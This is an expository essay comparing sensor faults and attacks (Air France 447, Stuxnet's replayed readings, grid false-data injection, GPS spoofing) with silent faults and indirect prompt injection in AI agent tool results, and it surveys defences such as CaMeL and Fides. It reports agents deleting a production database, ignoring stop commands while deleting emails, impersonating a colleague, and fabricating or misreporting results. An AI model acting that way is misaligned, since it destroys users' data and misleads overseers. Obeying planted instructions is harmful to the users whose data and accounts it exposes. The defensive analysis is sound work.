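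The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight directors, but this crew never did so. BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s, and apparently none of those crews switched them off either. In two of those cases, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

### A stall warning that fell silent

In simplified form, the A330's stall warning worked like this:

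```
if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots:
    treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid
    give no stall warning
else if the highest valid angle exceeds the threshold:
    sound the stall warning
```

The 60-knot rule is a plausibility check. Angle-of-attack vanes need enough airflow to align them, so at very low speeds they could cause false stall warnings. But on flight 447 the angle of attack passed 40 degrees. The air met the Pitot probes so steeply that they measured too little pressure, and all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The software then discarded the angle readings, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall.

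When the copilot lowered the nose about half a minute later, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. The warning could therefore start when a pilot correctly lowered the nose and stop when he wrongly raised it. The flight data don't show that this misled him, though. The warning restarted ten times, and BEA found a correlation with nose-up inputs in two of those cases.

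A comparison with the inertial data could have shown that the vanes had enough airflow. Even at the end of the recording, the aircraft was falling at 108 knots and moving over the ground at 107, a combined speed of about 152 knots. The system could also have kept the stall warning on until a valid reading showed that the angle of attack had fallen. Storing an old value was disastrous on Mars Polar Lander, where the false touchdown signal had already ended, but a stall doesn't end just because the readings become invalid.

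The low speed readings had already cut the stall warning short once. The warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold that depends on the Mach number, and in cruise the aircraft normally flies only about 1.5 degrees below that threshold. Seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the false Mach numbers probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. Two warnings that should have lasted several seconds ended in less than one, and the other copilot asked, "What is that?"

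Still, the 60-knot rule can't explain why the pilots lost control. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the rule silenced it, and neither copilot mentioned it. By then, the BEA says, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

### The pilots, the design and the courts

BEA's summary lists six events that led to the accident. One is the icing and its effects on the automation, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. The earlier cases partly support this emphasis on the crew, because the 13 crews in them faced similar failures and kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents.

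The design depended on pilots diagnosing the problem, and the same cases show that other crews often failed to do this too. BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not identify the problem. Nearly all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant.

The cockpit messages and alerts did little to help the pilots. The flight control computers changed mode because of a check designed for events such as the icing of several probes, but the pilots received no message that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The screen instead listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of the protections. An alert for leaving the selected altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

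French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the crash. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies, finding some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court reversed this and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each the maximum of €225,000 and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

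Prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier sensor problems, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, so the verdict doesn't refute its account. "Solely and entirely" would go too far as a description of the physical causes, since the simulation shows how much the nose-up inputs mattered. But the earlier incidents had given both companies good reason to doubt that crews would recognise the problem and use the procedure.

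### Four kinds of fallback

After rejecting an input, a system can continue in a reduced mode, hold its last command, stop, or hand over to a person. These fallbacks have different requirements.

| Fallback | Time | Information | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in a reduced mode | Can last for hours if the mode is stable | A safe way to act without the rejected input | Someone who knows what no longer works |
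| Hold the last command | Only as long as that command stays safe | How quickly the command goes out of date | Nobody, if the fault clears soon enough |
| Stop | Enough to reach a safe state | Which states are safe to stay in | Someone to restart or finish the work |
| Hand over | Enough for the person to notice, understand and act | The cause, the current state and what still works | Someone practised and ready |

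Flight 447 used three of these at once. The flight controls continued in a reduced mode, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and the engines held their last thrust. Just before it disconnected, the automatic system had reduced thrust slightly to slow the aircraft, so the engines were held at 84% of their rated fan speed when level flight needed 95%. A held command can be unsuitable if the system was in the middle of an adjustment.

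An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can fly for a while without an airspeed reading. In the emergency procedure, pilots do this by setting a known pitch angle and thrust. A computer could in principle do the same, because the inertial units still measured pitch and roll. The left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the longest loss in the earlier cases lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. If the computer had held the aircraft steady for a few minutes, the fault would probably have ended, or the pilots would at least have had time to understand it. The computer would need reliable pitch data and a thrust setting suited to the aircraft's weight and altitude.

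The handover failed partly because the pilots' training didn't match the situation. All three had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But pilots practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, and the exercise did not include the stream of messages that appeared on flight 447. The copilots also had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude.

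### When an agent can safely pause

Unlike an airliner in flight, most AI agents can stop safely in the middle of their work. An agent writing a report, for example, can wait overnight for an answer. Withholding a number that fails a check, as SilentGuard does, is also safe if nobody urgently needs the number.

Pausing is dangerous if the situation gets worse during the wait or if the agent has left an action half done. For example, an agent that has withdrawn money for a transfer but not yet deposited it should finish or reverse the transfer before pausing. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) similarly says that the value of a stop button depends partly on whether the system aborts an action in progress, finishes the current step or can undo it.

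*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. In 60 cases, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved systems that mostly acted on their own. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. No person could take over that quickly, so the protection has to come earlier, by limiting what the agent can delete.

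In 42 cases, someone tried to intervene but failed to regain control. One user's agent began mass-deleting her emails, and the stop commands she repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, she had lost more than 200 emails. These counts cover only publicly reported cases, so they don't show how common such failures are. But they are a good reason to put the stop control in the harness, where it doesn't depend on the model obeying a message.

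If an agent needs an answer by a deadline, it also needs a plan for what to do if none comes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, lets an agent ask a question with fixed options and a default. In its example, a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling only one. The default should be the option easiest to reverse, which here is probably to cancel nothing yet.

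### Whether agents hand over at the right time

An agent that hands over every decision saves nobody any work. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) compare the expected harm from an error with the burden of asking, as one would for a doubtful sensor reading. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

The researchers tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Model size did not predict these thresholds. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of combinations of model and condition.

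Telling GPT-5-mini how bad a wrong action would be compared with asking, and letting it reason longer, raised its share of correct choices between the two from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model made almost no mistakes after training on worked examples of the calculation, even on a new kind of task. But when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The same training would probably help less with a tool that has a silent fault, because the tool doesn't report how likely it is to be wrong.

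The rule also assumes that the person decides correctly, which flight 447 shows is not always true. Suppose a wrong action costs *c*ᵥ, asking costs *c*ₐ, and the person is wrong with probability *h*. Asking then costs *c*ₐ + *hc*ᵥ on average, and an agent that is right with probability *p* should ask only when

*p* < 1 − *h* − *c*ₐ/*c*ᵥ.

If the costs stay the same and the person is wrong 20% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 55%. A better handover lowers *h*, so asking is worthwhile more often.

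Agents also have to notice when they need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary information from programming and database tasks, or made it ambiguous or contradictory, and gave agents a tool for asking a person. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. Training improved this judgement in a model with 32 billion parameters. But with success rates this low, a designer can't rely on the agent alone to start a handover, so a failed check in the harness should be able to start one too.

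### What to tell the person who takes over

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a handover include the original request, the progress so far, the reason for stopping and the evidence for it, the saved state of the work, and a suggested next step. Of these, flight 447's pilots most needed the reason for stopping, which they didn't get.

Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices and finds that the 26th is for ten times the amount on the purchase order. It should report that the two amounts conflict and that it hasn't established which document is wrong, because "Payment process interrupted" would describe only the consequence. It should also report that 25 payments have gone through and none is in progress, give the next payment deadline, and explain what will happen if nobody replies. If it suggests calling the supplier, it should label this as a suggestion, because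 a person under pressure may follow it, just as the copilot probably followed the flight director.

The person also has to be ready. Wang and colleagues include a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged. Someone who approves hundreds of correct agent actions may similarly stop checking them. Occasional practice with realistic faults would help, especially if it included the confusing messages a real fault produces.

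Finally, both sides need to know who is in control. On flight 447, the left-hand copilot took over the controls at 2:11:37, and the other copilot took them back almost immediately without saying so. Under the CHAP proposal, when one person hands tasks to another at the end of a shift, the transfer takes effect only after the recipient accepts it. An agent's harness could apply the same rule in both directions. The agent would keep the work in a safe state until someone accepted it, and would not resume on its own just because the faulty tool gave plausible answers again.

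## Falsified data and why checks for random faults miss it

Ice on Air France 447's probes made the three airspeed readings disagree, so the computers could reject them. An attacker who could set the readings would choose three false speeds that agreed. Voting, residual and plausibility checks work well when a sensor's errors don't depend on the check, but an attacker can study the check, choose values that pass it, and change several readings at once.

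*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) explains that engineers usually assume a disturbance either stays within known bounds or follows a known probability distribution. Neither assumption is safe when the disturbance comes from an attacker. Two independent sensors are unlikely to fail together by chance, but that gives no protection against someone who can alter both.

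### False readings that leave the residual unchanged

The control centre of a power grid can't measure every quantity it needs, so it estimates some of them from meter readings. In a simplified linear model of the grid, the readings are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities, and *e* contains the meters' small errors. The matrix *H* describes what each meter should read for any given *x*. The centre calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then the residual *z* − *Hx̂*. If the residual is too large, the centre concludes that at least one reading is bad.

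Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some false readings always pass this test. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best-fit calculation is linear, so the estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the same as before. This works for any *c*, however large.

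In a small example, one line supplies two towns. One meter measures the power going to town A, another the power going to town B, and a third the power on the shared line. The true values are 30, 20 and 50 megawatts, and each meter has a small error.

| Readings | Town A | Town B | Line | A + B − line | Estimates for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30.3 | 19.9 | 49.9 | 0.3 | 30.2 and 19.8 |
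| A raised by 12 | 42.3 | 19.9 | 49.9 | 12.3 | 38.2 and 15.8 |
| A and line both raised by 12 | 42.3 | 19.9 | 61.9 | 0.3 | 42.2 and 19.8 |
| A raised by 12, B lowered by 12 | 42.3 | 7.9 | 49.9 | 0.3 | 42.2 and 7.8 |

The best fit spreads the gap in the fifth column equally over the three meters, so each residual is a third of the gap. A large error in one meter therefore produces a large residual. In the last two rows, the attacker has changed two meters by matching amounts, so the residual is the same as for unaltered readings. Two random faults would rarely match like this.

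In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to control only 10 of them to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. Real attacks would be much harder. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are in guarded places, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids. The proof shows that an informed attacker can defeat the residual test, but not that grids are easy to attack.

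The count identity for tool results has the same weakness, since it misses wrong counts that are consistent with each other.

### Replayed readings in Stuxnet

An attacker who doesn't know the equations can copy readings that the system has already accepted. Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, did this. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007. The plant enriched uranium gas in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, and this version attacked the system that protected them from problems such as excess pressure.

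The malicious code sat inside the industrial controllers, between the sensor signals and the plant's control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The plant's program kept running, but it received false inputs and its commands had no effect. The operators' screens and any alarm software received the same recording.

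*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, adds that the code first waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. The timing helped make the recording believable, because steady readings are normal in a steady plant. The replayed values would also pass most checks. They were within range, changed at realistic rates and agreed with each other, because the plant had really produced them together.

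A test for exact repetition could have exposed this recording, since real sensor noise doesn't repeat every 21 seconds. But an attacker who expected the test could add different random noise to each repetition.

Replaying recorded readings could not affect the separate devices that controlled the pressure-relief valves, because they used their own sensors. Langner thinks the code changed the calibration of those sensors so that the devices treated any pressure as normal. The Lion Air vane was also miscalibrated, but by accident.

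Langner says the replay was part of the earlier version of Stuxnet, and that many accounts mistakenly attribute it to the better-known later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed. The later version suspended the plant's control program, so a display reading the controller's memory would have kept showing the last normal speed. This stuck value would have looked right because the speed was supposed to be constant. No outsider knows how much damage the earlier version did, if any.

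### False positions from satellite navigation

Attackers can also deceive a sensor without touching it or its software. Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from weak radio signals, which a transmitter on the ground can interfere with. EASA (2026) distinguishes jamming, which stops a receiver from locking onto the satellites, from spoofing, which uses counterfeit signals to give it a false position or time. Jamming usually causes a detected failure, while successful spoofing produces wrong data that appears valid.

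Official figures often combine the two:

- EASA lists 43 flight information regions, the areas into which countries divide airspace, as mainly affected by jamming and spoofing in the week to 25 November 2026. Its list for the previous 30 days has 49.
- Six countries around the Baltic reported recurring interference to the council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in June 2025. Interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of that year, and 27.4% of the region's flights in April, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* (2025).
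- JMIC (2026), the Joint Maritime Information Center, counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. By 3 May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and below the March level.

*Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, counts only lost GPS signals. These rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The count leaves out cases where a receiver kept reporting a false position, which is more deceptive than a lost signal.

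A second satellite receiver does little against spoofing, because both receivers pick up the same false signals. Comparing the position with other kinds of measurement works better. EASA lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and true airspeed as a symptom of spoofing. This is very similar to the impossible wind that can reveal a blocked airspeed probe. EASA's analysts also look for pairs of positions that an aircraft could only travel between at an impossible speed.

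That speed test catches a crude attack, in which an aircraft seems to jump 100 nautical miles in a minute. It would miss a false position that drifted away from the true one at 5 knots, even though the error would reach 5 nautical miles after an hour. Some aircraft use satellite positions to correct their inertial units, so the combined position can follow the false one, as an observer's estimate can follow a slow drift.

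Spoofing can trigger a terrain warning when there is no terrain nearby, and some crews have climbed without first coordinating with air traffic control. In their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), EASA and EUROCONTROL expect interference to continue and find that no technical solution can reach every aircraft type soon. For the next few years, the plan relies mainly on procedures, monitoring and ground-based radio beacons.

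### Authenticated readings and protected sensors

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a reading and whether anyone changed it on the way. The sender attaches a code that it can produce only with a secret key. If the code also covers the time or a sequence number, the receiver can reject a recorded reading that someone sends again.

Authenticating messages would stop an attacker who can only alter them between a meter and the control centre, but not one who controls the meter, because the meter would authenticate the false value. Similarly, a spoofed navigation receiver can sign a position that it calculated from counterfeit signals, so authentication has to begin with the satellites. But many ships, and the built-in receivers of all aircraft, use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is simple to imitate, according to Todd Humphreys in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's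 *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

In Stuxnet's case, where the plant checked the code would have mattered most, because the attacker would have controlled any check inside the infected controller.

Another defence is to protect some sensors so well that an attacker can't change their readings. In the example of the two towns, protecting the line meter alone is not enough, because the attacker can still raise A and lower B by the same amount. Protecting any two of the three meters is enough to expose a large false reading from the third. In general, the readings from the protected meters must be enough to calculate every unknown quantity. A hidden attack must leave those readings unchanged, so the only possible shift *c* is zero.

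Small false changes can still pass the residual test, because it has to tolerate ordinary meter errors. Liu and colleagues show how an attacker can use this tolerance to increase the effect of an attack.

### A secret test signal

A controller can test whether its readings are live by adding small random changes to its commands and looking for their effects. Suppose it randomly nudges a valve up or down once a second, and each nudge moves the next pressure reading by 0.5 units in the same direction. The reading also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, which hides the effect of any single nudge.

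Let *w*ₖ be +1 for an upward nudge and −1 for a downward one, and let *y*ₖ be the next reading's difference from normal. The controller averages the product over *N* readings:

*T* = (*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

*T* should be about 0.5 if the readings are live and about 0 if they are a recording, because a recording contains the effects of old nudges unrelated to the new ones. With 100 readings, noise changes *T* by about 0.1, so the controller can tell the two cases apart within two minutes.

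The nudges slightly disturb the process all the time. Smaller nudges disturb it less but take longer to detect. If they move the reading by only 0.1 units, the controller needs 25 times as many readings for the same confidence.

The signal also has to stay secret, because an attacker who can see the commands can calculate the proper response and add it to the recording. Stuxnet's code could read the controller's inputs and outputs, so a separate device would have had to generate and check the nudges. The test detects only readings that don't respond to the nudges, so it misses a constant added to a live reading. That reading still follows every nudge, and with equal numbers of upward and downward nudges, the constant cancels out of the sum and *T* stays close to 0.5.

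### Why half the sensors is the limit

A system may need to detect an attack and also recover the true state despite it. Fawzi and colleagues worked out when recovery is possible. In their model, the defender knows the system's equations but not which sensors the attacker controls. The attacker can make those sensors report any values but can't switch to other sensors later.

If two of a car's four speed sensors read 100 km/h and the other two read 110, either pair could be the corrupted one. Both explanations fit the readings perfectly, so there is no way to calculate which is correct.

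The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose two possible states differ by *v*, and at most 2*q* sensors would give different readings for them at some point during the measurements. One can split those sensors into two groups of at most *q*. The first state with one group corrupted can then produce the same data as the second state with the other group corrupted. To guarantee recovery of the state despite *q* corrupted sensors, every possible difference *v* must therefore affect the readings of more than 2*q* sensors. A system with *p* sensors has at most *p* that respond, so *q* must be less than *p*/2.

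Once an attacker controls half the sensors, no method can guarantee recovery unless the defender has other information, such as which sensors are protected. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost all systems of this kind can recover when fewer than half their sensors are corrupted, if they collect enough readings over time. With five sensors, for example, they can recover from two corrupted ones.

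But having more than half the sensors intact isn't always enough. In a single set of readings from the two towns, a change in town A's demand affects only two meters, A and the line. To recover from one corrupted meter, the centre would need at least three meters that register the change. It can tell from the gap of 12.3 that something is wrong, but not which meter to reject.

The calculation can also be very slow, because the most reliable method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues offer a much faster method, but it is guaranteed to work only under stricter conditions. Their basic results don't account for ordinary noise, which would make small attacks harder to distinguish from random errors.

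### False facts and hidden instructions in tool results

An AI agent often reads text that strangers can write, including web pages, emails and shared documents. An attacker can put a false fact there, such as a wrong account number on an invoice, or add instructions in the hope that the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection.

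*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction for the agent to forward a private message to an outside address. The email tool works correctly and returns exactly what the mailbox contains.

| Check | Why a false fact can pass | Why an instruction can pass |
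|---|---|---|
| Format | The attacker's account number has the right number of digits | An email may contain any text |
| Range | An invoice for $480 instead of $400 is still an ordinary amount | Text has no numerical range |
| Majority vote | The attacker can publish several pages that agree | Agreement between pages doesn't show what the user wants |

Majority votes are especially weak on the open web. They can work when fewer than half of a fixed set of sensors are compromised, but an attacker can keep adding web pages. If an agent consults five pages and three belong to the attacker, the vote will favor the false claim.

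Limiting a tool's output to a very narrow format can help keep out instructions. A tool that may return only "yes" or "no" cannot pass along a request to forward an email, but its answer can still be false.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or use filters to look for them. Costa and colleagues object that these defences only make an attack less likely to succeed. Developers can also have a person approve each action, but people tire of the requests, and an attacker may deceive them too. A more dependable approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and use ordinary code to limit what it can do.

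*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing any untrusted data. A second model reads documents and extracts values from them but can't call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

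Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The program might read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step that forwards the user's emails, because the program is already written when it reads the invoice, but the text can still supply the wrong account number. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that account numbers come only from its own supplier records, which then serve as the protected sensor.

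Fixing the program in advance is harder when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, it has to read the list to find out what to do. Fides, the system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes, but labels all data as trusted or untrusted:

1. If untrusted text enters the model's prompt, everything the model then decides counts as untrusted.
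2. Ordinary code blocks consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address, when they depend on untrusted data.
3. To avoid blocking too much, the system can store an untrusted result under a name. The planning model can pass the result to another tool by name without reading it.
4. If the planning model needs a fact from the stored text, a separate model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format.

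The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack. Without rules, some attacks succeeded against each design they tested, including Fides, so hiding the text was not enough. When both agents were under the same kind of strict enforcement, Fides completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, hiding and retrieving data made Fides perform 6.3% worse than the basic agent.

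Those models are old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line environment for coding agents that also tracks where information comes from. In testing, it stopped every attack without asking the user to approve anything, even when the attacker could choose everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. Giving the attacker that much control is a much stronger test than trying a list of known attacks, because the result doesn't depend on the model resisting any of them. The environment also completed more tasks than the other defences that stopped every attack.

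All of these systems depend on correct labels and rules. If an attacker can write to a database that the designer has marked as trusted, the system will treat planted text as safe, much as a control centre would accept false readings from a protected meter that someone had managed to alter. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods in which another language model writes the rules from the user's request. This saves work, but the protection then depends on that model writing good rules.

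A 0% attack rate also covers only the harmful actions that the test counts as attacks. If a supplier's email gives a false delivery date and the user asks for a summary, an agent can obey every rule and still repeat the date. A label can show the user that the date came from an untrusted email, but checking the date requires a source that the sender doesn't control.

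## Where the comparison between sensors and tool results fails

The case for giving AI agents the engineers' defences is an argument from precedent, with three premises:

1. Controllers and agents both act on representations of the world, such as readings and messages, and never on the world itself.
2. Silent faults occur in tools as well as in sensors.
3. The defences that worked for sensors depend on conditions that agents also meet.

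If all three are true, the defences should work for agents too.

The first two premises are well supported. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, takes the first from the safety researcher Richard Cook, who observed that people who run software see only screens and displays, never the system itself. Hochstein adds that software components likewise receive only signals from one another. Audits of real APIs support the second premise. The third is much weaker, because each defence requires different conditions, and tools differ greatly in which conditions they meet.

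### Relations between results

A residual test needs a law that connects the measurements, such as the one relating speed to acceleration. Most text follows no such law. For example, the other facts in a database don't determine what a customer's complaint should say.

Structured results are an exception. Dip and colleagues list several relations beyond the ones they tested. For example, the pages of a long list shouldn't overlap, sorted results should be in order, and a record should contain a new value after the agent has written it. But these relations describe how a database should behave, so a false record can satisfy all of them.

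An undamaged file can still mislead an agent if its content is out of date. In an example from *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), an assistant retrieves a maintenance procedure that a newer one has replaced and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Checks on the file's integrity and on the search would both pass. A version number would help only if someone had recorded that the newer procedure replaces the old one.

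### Failure rates

Engineers can decide how many sensors an aircraft needs partly because they know roughly how often one fails. KNKT could estimate a rate for the 737 MAX's vanes because airlines record flight hours. Pan and colleagues explain that reports of AI failures rarely record exposure, the number of tasks or tool calls in which a failure could have happened. Without that number, readers can't tell whether ten reported failures occurred in 100 calls or a million.

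Even when the distance driven is known, a rate is easy to misread. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest random model predicts. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, which is too large to distinguish the decline from no change.

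An error rate measured for an agent's tool also goes out of date faster than one measured for a sensor. An aircraft vane stays much the same for years, but a company can change an API within a day. Pan and colleagues say that evidence from one configuration may stop being valid when someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

Aviation's failure estimates are less reliable than they look. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that most such estimates cover only random hardware failures and assume that those failures are independent. She has examined hundreds of accident reports, and in nearly every case an estimate had shown that the accident couldn't or wouldn't happen. The estimates that agents lack are therefore useful for dealing with worn-out parts, but much less useful for dealing with design errors.

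### Requests that the agent writes

A tool's result depends on the query the agent writes, so the error can be in the query, whereas a vane measures the same angle no matter which computer reads it.

Li and colleagues followed 94 runs that ended with an empty search result. In 11 of them, the model had tried a different search term, but none found matching records. One model removed the filter and got 42,619,384 people, most of them irrelevant, so its attempted fix introduced a new silent fault. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user in its final answer that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a number.

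Rewording a request can also defeat a standard protection against duplicate actions. A payment service, for example, can recognise a repeated request by a key calculated from the request's contents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model generates each retry afresh, so the wording may change and the key may no longer match. A flight computer doesn't have this problem because it sends the same command each time it repeats one.

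### Data that can redirect the controller

A false angle-of-attack reading can make a flight computer issue the wrong command, but it can't change the rule the computer follows. An agent doesn't have this separation between instructions and data. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, explain that harnesses often add a tool's output to the same context as everything else the model reads, where it can influence all later reasoning. This makes prompt injection possible, but a document written in good faith can also redirect an agent. For example, an agent asked only to summarize a manual might restart a server because the manual tells readers to do so before continuing.

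### A controller that varies from run to run

Regulators require critical flight software to behave deterministically, which means that the same inputs always produce the same response. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how far agents are from this. They gave 15 models each task five times, with the deliberate randomness in word choice turned off where the provider allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

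(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The researchers averaged these scores over all tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rewording the instructions noticeably affected many agents, while technical faults such as failed calls had little effect on most of them. The second result is encouraging for detected failures, but the tests did not include wrong values that looked plausible.

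This variation makes defences that rely on the model harder to test. An agent that catches a particular fault in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of catching it five times in a row, so five successful tests are weak evidence that it always will. A check in the harness gives the same result every time it receives the same data.

An agent's beliefs about the world are also harder to inspect than a control system's. *What SCADA taught me about AI systems*, a short note by an engineer, warns that industrial control assumes a more explicit model of the process than language models have. Investigators could identify the wrong attitude value in Schiaparelli's software, but an agent's beliefs may be spread across thousands of words of context, some of which the model may not use.

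### Where agents have an advantage

Some differences make agents easier to defend, and the most useful is that there can be more time to correct a mistake. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control partly to deliberate slack, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes harm. A company can give its agents similar slack by holding payments for an hour before sending them.

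Extra queries also cost little. Li and colleagues spent less than $8 on their whole study, using only services that charged two cents or less per call. An aircraft can't carry a new sensor for every doubtful reading, but an agent can ask a tool a slightly different question. For instance, if a filtered search finds nothing, the agent can repeat it without the filter to see whether the database contains any relevant records.

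Some actions can be undone, but restoring an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to fix a failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that it would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored.

In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

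Finally, a language model can read documentation and reason about a source. When Li and colleagues' tool descriptions listed the accepted terms, models usually chose correctly even if the user used different words. Asked for "catch-all" email domains, they used the database's term "accept_all" in 22 of 23 attempts. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that language models add most in industrial plants when recovery depends on knowledge that engineers did not list in advance. In its proposed design, the model plans the recovery but has no authority to carry it out.

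Models often fail to use this ability. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs, and in 19 they mentioned it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the study left out runs in which such evidence had kept the task from failing. Claude annotated the runs. In 52 of the 88 runs that people had also labeled, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake they had marked as decisive. People have not yet repeated the annotation on a sample of runs.

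### Three tool results

The argument from precedent has to be tested on particular tools, because no single answer covers them all. The table compares three common results.

| Condition | Filtered database count | Summary of a web page | Test report on the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results obey a known relation | Yes, the counts must add up | Rarely | Partly, since the same code should usually give the same result |
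| Extra checks are cheap | Yes | Rereading the page is cheap, but tracing its sources may not be | Usually |
| The agent can't influence the result | No, it writes the query | No, it chooses the page | No, it writes the code and perhaps the tests |
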